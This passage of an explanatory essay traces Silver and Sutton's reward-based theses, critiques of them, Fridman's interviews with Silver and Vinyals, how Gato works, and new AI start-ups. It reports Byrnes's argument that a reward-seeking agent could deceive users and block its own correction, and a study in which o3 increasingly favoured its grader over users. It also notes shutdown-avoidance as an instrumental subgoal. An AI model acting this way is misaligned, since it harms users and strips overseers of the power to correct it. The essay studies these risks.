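A year later Silver, Sutton and two colleagues published a stronger version of the thesis, *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. A squirrel that needs to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and outwit other squirrels.

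Peter Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), arguing that many tasks involve several conflicting aims, which a single number handles badly. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans and loses 10 for each vase it breaks. If its owner inherits a priceless vase, 10 points is too small a penalty, but a robot that has learned only from the combined score can't easily separate out the part that came from vases. A robot that kept separate scores could adjust. They also thought it unsafe to have a powerful agent maximise one number that might leave out something people care about. Silver's side can answer that any fixed set of priorities can usually be combined into one score. The objection is therefore strongest where nobody knows the right priorities in advance, which is probably the normal case outside games.

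### Rewards that people can change

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton took up the problem of choosing rewards. They argued that AI trained on human data was approaching its limits and that the next systems would learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, which a neural network would choose and combine to suit the user. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user was unhappy with the results, their feedback would change the combination.

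They presented this partly as a safety measure. They acknowledged that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in, but argued that people could correct an adjustable reward as problems appeared. In their version of a well-known thought experiment, an agent is told to make paperclips, and people who became concerned could change its reward well before it used up the planet's resources.

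Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes agreed that RL agents might become extremely capable, which is why the proposal worried him. If an agent is rewarded for satisfying users, it can earn that reward by helping them, but also by deceiving or manipulating them. Developers can correct such behaviour as long as they can notice it and the agent cannot stop them. A sufficiently capable agent might hide the problem or prevent the correction, since changing how it is rewarded could leave it with less reward as currently defined.

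We don't yet know whether training produces agents that care about reward in this way, but some evidence now suggests it can push them in that direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

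This supports the first part of Byrnes's argument, because the models had become more inclined to satisfy whatever was scoring them, even at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. It is much weaker evidence for the second part, because siding with a grader in a test is very different from resisting correction. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on the user's feedback being a good guide to what the user wants, and an agent that learns to please its grader would tend to make that feedback less reliable.

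Silver has since left DeepMind and, in January 2026, became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up whose stated mission is to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, through reinforcement learning. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six cofounders who joined later had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company is a more specific bet than the thesis he put to Fridman in 2020, when he was cautious about whether current RL methods would succeed.

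### What Fridman did not ask

Fridman asked Vinyals about existential threat in 2019, but he didn't ask Silver about the risks of AI, and the episode's outline has no segment on them. Three passages come close to the subject.

One concerns the last game against Lee. AlphaGo had suffered a delusion in the fourth game, and in the fifth the team was convinced it was having another. AlphaGo kept predicting that it would win, and it did. Silver concluded that once a system exceeds its designer's judgement, "you have to trust in them to know better than you". The fourth game supports the opposite conclusion, because AlphaGo was confident then too and was wrong. The team misjudged the fifth game because it had no reliable way to tell a delusion from a good position it didn't understand. KataGo's 99% confidence in lost positions shows that even a strong program's own estimate can't settle the question,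 though in Go, at least, the result shows who was right.

Later Fridman asked whether self-play might reach robotics and safety-critical uses such as driverless cars. Silver said he hoped such ideas would spread to all kinds of domains. He cited two research teams that had used AlphaZero's methods, one to plan chemical syntheses and the other to work on quantum computing. In both fields people can check an answer before acting on it, which a passenger in a driverless car can't do. Neither man mentioned delusions again, although a fault that appears in one game in five would matter more in a car.

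In the last passage, Silver answered a question about the meaning of life by describing a series of layers, each of which pursues its goal by creating the next. He borrowed part of this idea from the physicist Max Tegmark. Evolution produced brains, brains learned to set their own goals, and people now build systems that achieve some goals better than people can. Eventually, he said, those systems may set subgoals for parts of themselves. He presented this as a natural next step, but it is also where much of the worry about advanced AI begins, because gathering resources and avoiding being switched off are useful subgoals for almost any ultimate goal, including a harmless one. Silver's own account gives a reason to take this worry seriously, since evolution's only goal, in his terms, was reproduction, yet the brains it produced invented contraception.

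## The 2022 interview with Vinyals: Gato, sentience and AGI

Fridman opened his second interview with Vinyals, in July 2022, by asking whether AI could one day replace both interviewer and interviewee. Vinyals thought it might be possible in his lifetime, but asked, "do we want that?" (1:21). He would happily borrow a question or a phrase from an AI, but a conversation without humans would probably not interest him, just as people had cared about StarCraft agents mainly when they played against humans. (Bracketed times follow Karpathy's transcript and run nearly five minutes behind the episode's own outline.)

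Fridman suggested that developers could train a system to be exciting, since the internet holds plenty of data on what people find engaging. Vinyals thought this would be fun to try, though people would have to supply the labels because no formula measures excitement. Fridman added that excitement is probably easier to label than truth. Neither pursued the comparison, although rewarding a system only for excitement would favor falsehoods whenever they are more exciting than the truth.

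Vinyals had become more optimistic. He said that in 2019 he would have called such systems very far off, but imitation learning at internet scale had turned out much more powerful than he expected. Gato extended the same method from text to actions.

### How Gato works

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) introduced Gato two months before the interview. Vinyals co-wrote the paper and advised on the whole project. Gato uses one set of weights for everything it does, whereas AlphaStar needed a separate network for each StarCraft race. It is a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights, which was small even in 2022, because the team wanted it to control a robot arm in real time.

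Gato treats everything as a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. For text, these are 32,000 common words and pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999. Quantities on a continuous scale, such as the force on a robot's joint, use the next 1,024 numbers. Suppose a joystick's position runs from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right), and a player pushes it to 0.5. Gato divides the scale into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0:

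bin = (0.5 + 1) / 2 × 1,024 = 768

token = 32,000 + 768 = 32,768

When Gato outputs token 32,768, the software converts it back to about 0.5 and moves the joystick there.

Vinyals told Fridman that words, images and actions each have their own range of numbers. In the paper, however, button presses use the numbers from 0 to 1,023, which also stand for pieces of text, so only the context distinguishes the two. Gato cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers rather than a numbered token.

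Training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ m × log p(token | all earlier tokens)

where m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learns to predict the next word or the next move, but not the next picture on the screen. This is imitation learning, the method that gave AlphaGo and AlphaStar their start. Here, though, most of the examples came from other programs. DeepMind had trained specialist agents by RL on hundreds of tasks, and Gato learned from recordings of their better attempts. These recordings made up about 85% of the training mix, and text and captioned images made up the rest. Gato itself never learned from a reward, although Reed and colleagues note that nothing in the design rules that out.

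The team set random play at 0% and the specialist's score at 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human at 23 of 51 Atari games, and it stacked blocks with a real robot arm about as well as a system trained only for that. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

### A step towards AGI?

Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the project, wrote on Twitter in May 2022 that "the game is over" and that the remaining work was about scale. The paper concludes more cautiously that scaling up the approach could produce a useful general-purpose agent. Vinyals had tweeted that Gato was the beginning and not the end, and added "meow" (*gato* is Spanish for cat). He told Fridman that the beginning was the important part.

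Much of the dispute is about whether learning one task helps Gato learn another. If it doesn't, Gato is hundreds of specialists in one network, and each new skill requires a new specialist to copy. To test this, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data. They then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared the effects of different kinds of earlier training.

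| New task | Did adding data from other kinds of task help? | Did earlier training on only text and images help? |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Yes | No |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Yes, a little | No, it did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No | Yes |
| Boxing on Atari | No | No |

A network with no earlier training seemed to do best on the boxing game. The team suggests this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

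Another comparison suggests that sharing one network across tasks reduced performance. A network of the same size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato did so at 23. The gap may be partly because Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training mix. Reed and colleagues expect a larger Gato to do better, and in their tests of three sizes, the bigger networks consistently scored higher.

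The best evidence for transfer comes from the robot arm. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts. The gain is large, but the two tasks are very similar.

Vinyals said Gato was worse than the specialists it had learned from. He hoped that knowledge from text might start to help a larger model play Atari, but said, "that moment, we didn't quite see" (32:54). *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review by researchers who work on robots and simulated agents, likewise found that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one network, though they too expected improvement with scale.

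He also suggested representing Gato's actions as words, so that the network could use what it had already learned from language. Gato's code for "up" in Atari has no built-in connection to the word "up".

Later agents have moved in that direction by starting from a language model. Szot and colleagues describe one, GEA, in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024). They took a model that already handled text and images and trained it to control robots, play video games and operate software. Imitation alone left it poor at recovering from its own mistakes, so they added RL. GEA then matched or came close to specialist systems on many tests. It picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated homes 83% of the time, better than an RL agent that had direct access to the simulator's data. GEA is better evidence than Gato that general knowledge helps an agent act, though Gato had already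 shown that one network could hold many skills.

### What was missing

Early in the interview, before discussing Gato, Vinyals listed several things that the models of 2022 lacked. He called the models "passive observers of the data" (10:52) because they learned from records of what people had done and never from the results of their own actions. This is much less true now, because developers routinely train models with reinforcement learning after imitation, as OpenAI did with o3. The models then learn from their own attempts during training.

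Models still mostly stop learning once training ends. Vinyals pointed out that AlphaGo, AlphaStar and language models all had fixed weights by the time the public saw them. When a language model seems to learn during a conversation, it is only using its working memory, the text in front of it. Vinyals, by then a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, discussed the problem again with the podcaster Jacob Effron the day after Google's 2026 developer conference. According to 凤凰网科技's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese translation of that interview, he still considered continual learning from real experience the most important missing piece.

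In 2022, working memory held "about 2,000 words" (12:19), less than a short chapter of a book. Gato's limit was lower, at 1,024 tokens. One image can take up more than a hundred tokens, so in some games Gato's input covered only the last few moments. The main obstacle to a longer memory was the computation required. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length takes four times as many comparisons. Since 2024, some of Google's Gemini models have accepted a million tokens, enough for several long books.

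A longer working memory does not by itself carry anything over to the next conversation. Vinyals told Effron that memory might be the next big advance after reasoning. He preferred giving a model something like a personal filing system to training different weights for each user. This would leave the weights fixed, so it would work around the gap he described in 2022 more than close it. It may also be safer, because a user can find and delete a mistake in a file much more easily than among billions of weights.

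His last complaint was that developers trained every new model from scratch, throwing away the weights of the old one. He found this "very sad" (19:15). He described one partial answer, Flamingo, a DeepMind model that can discuss images. The team froze Chinchilla, a finished language model with 70 billion weights, and added about 10 billion new weights for vision. GEA, which also builds on an existing model, shows that this kind of reuse has caught on. But adding a skill to a finished model is easier than growing it into a larger one, which Vinyals called extraordinarily hard. He did not know whether the next language model could use anything from Chinchilla.

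All these gaps affected what Vinyals most wanted to see, a network that people could teach. He hoped that in five to ten years someone might teach a trained model to play StarCraft by talking to it, showing it examples and giving it the game's Wikipedia page. It might not play as well as AlphaStar, but it would not need a separate training run for the game. As a measure of progress towards AGI, he suggested that after systems that scored 100% at Go or StarCraft, the next might score 20% at "all tasks" (1:02:51).

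Vinyals said Gato already showed that a model could be prompted to play simple Atari games, but this is true only of games it had trained on. A demonstration told Gato which of its known tasks to perform. In early tests on new tasks, Reed and colleagues found that demonstrations made no significant difference, so Gato's weights had to be retrained for it to learn a new task.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

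Vinyals had recently co-written a paper on emergent abilities, where small language models do no better than chance at a task and larger ones suddenly succeed. He stressed that no theory explained these jumps, but guessed that they occur in tasks with several steps, such as maths problems, because a model that gets any step wrong gets no credit. Recognising an animal in a photograph takes only one step, which he suggested was why performance on that task improves smoothly as networks grow.

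A ten-step problem shows how this could work. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the success rate goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Accuracy on each step improves steadily, but anyone who looks only at final answers sees almost no progress and then a jump. Vinyals said that measuring the parts of a task separately might reveal a smoother curve.

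Vinyals saw this mainly as a nuisance for research. His team had used small models to work out how much data a large one would need, and such forecasts had saved a lot of computing power. For harder tasks, he said, "not everything can be extrapolated" (1:38:10), so some questions could only be answered by building the large model. He did not mention that the same would apply to dangerous abilities. If an ability appears without earlier signs, the early warning he had hoped for in 2019 is harder to get.

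### Tool, being and sentience

When Vinyals explained that Gato counts as an agent because it can act, Fridman asked at what point a neural network becomes "a being versus a tool" (28:41). Vinyals replied that the ability to act seemed necessary for something to be "more alive", but probably wasn't enough.

They came back to sentience because of LaMDA, a Google language model. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had said publicly that it was sentient. Fridman asked whether Vinyals had ever, even briefly, thought this about a system. "Never, absolutely never", Vinyals said (1:41:02), not even with AlphaStar.

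His main reason was that living things seemed to him orders of magnitude more complex than neural networks. He had learned some biology from working on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said that anyone with the right software could create a language model with "10 lines of code" and a copy of the internet (1:45:59). He wanted researchers to explain this to the public, partly because people who use AI products need to know what is safe.

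Vinyals was more confident than his argument justified. The ten lines describe how to train a network, but not what the trained network does with its billions of weights. Evolution by natural selection also takes only a few lines to describe, and it produced brains. Fridman raised a different objection, that complexity might not be necessary for sentience. Vinyals answered that he was giving his personal view and that nobody should tell other people how to feel about these systems. He may well have been right about LaMDA, but his argument leaves unclear what evidence should change his mind about a later system.

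Vinyals also doubted that an intelligent system needs to be conscious. He thought it could learn, teach and challenge people without consciousness, and he had not spent much time on how to add it. Fridman disagreed and expected something like consciousness to emerge naturally. He predicted a civil rights movement for robots, and perhaps laws to stop a customer-service program from appearing sentient. Vinyals agreed that society should discuss such questions early.

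### Human level and beyond

In the last few minutes, Fridman asked whether an AGI that reached human-level intelligence and went far beyond it would arrive in Vinyals's lifetime. Vinyals was "definitely convinced" about human level (2:04:03), because imitating people might be enough to get there. Going beyond it would take reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. Go has an obvious one, but he wasn't sure anyone could define a reward that would take a general human-level system further. He called going further "not so clear in my lifetime" (2:05:02), though he said people would certainly try, in the hope of creating superhuman scientists.

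Vinyals gave imitation a much larger role than Silver did. This was a striking change from 2019, when he doubted that the statistical approach could even pass the Turing test. He now thought scale was necessary, though perhaps not sufficient without a few more breakthroughs. But he and Silver agreed that surpassing humans depends on reward.

Fridman then asked whether a world with billions of such agents made him afraid or excited. Vinyals worried about their number. He said that too many people already strain the planet's resources, and he thought there should perhaps be a limit on "digital entities" too, if the energy supply didn't impose one. Society would "need to just work together" to decide how much growth was reasonable (2:06:59). He would not be happy with more than one robot for every human. He was most excited about giving people access to knowledge and resources they lack.

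The ratio is hard to apply to software because the number of running copies can grow from one to a thousand within a day. He didn't say who would set the limit or enforce it. Earlier he had said that AI laboratories should consult people other than their own researchers, and had praised the growing number of conference workshops on safety and ethics. He did not believe it was too late to start (1:55:11).

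As in 2019, neither man discussed how to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend. But "A Generalist Agent", the Gato paper that Vinyals co-wrote, warns that the tools for preventing harm from generalist agents are underdeveloped, and that AGI safety may become harder when one agent controls many kinds of body. The researchers hoped that skills would transfer between tasks, but they also note that an agent might carry fighting moves from an arcade game into a setting where they do damage. DeepMind did not release Gato to users.

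### From Gemini to Discovery Loop

Vinyals went on to lead Gemini with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Noam Shazeer. According to 凤凰网科技, he said in the 2026 interview with Effron that if people had seen today's models seven years earlier (in 2019, when he first spoke to Fridman), many would have said AGI had arrived. He thought the standard had risen. He cared less about making models into champions at maths or programming than about whether they could learn new rules, adapt to new surroundings and improve with experience, which is close to the goal he had set in 2019.

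He left Google in August 2026 after 13 years, according to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026). He, Dean, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that it had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion by December.

Discovery Loop plans to automate the cycle of proposing experiments, running them and learning from the results, with thousands running at once. It expects this to work on any problem "with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. That condition fits what Vinyals told Fridman about going beyond human level, because a measurable outcome can serve as a reward.

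The company will start with machine-learning research and use the results to improve its own technology. It says it wants AI to be a positive and empowering force for humanity. But if the plan works, it will also speed up AI development, leaving less time to notice problems and change direction.
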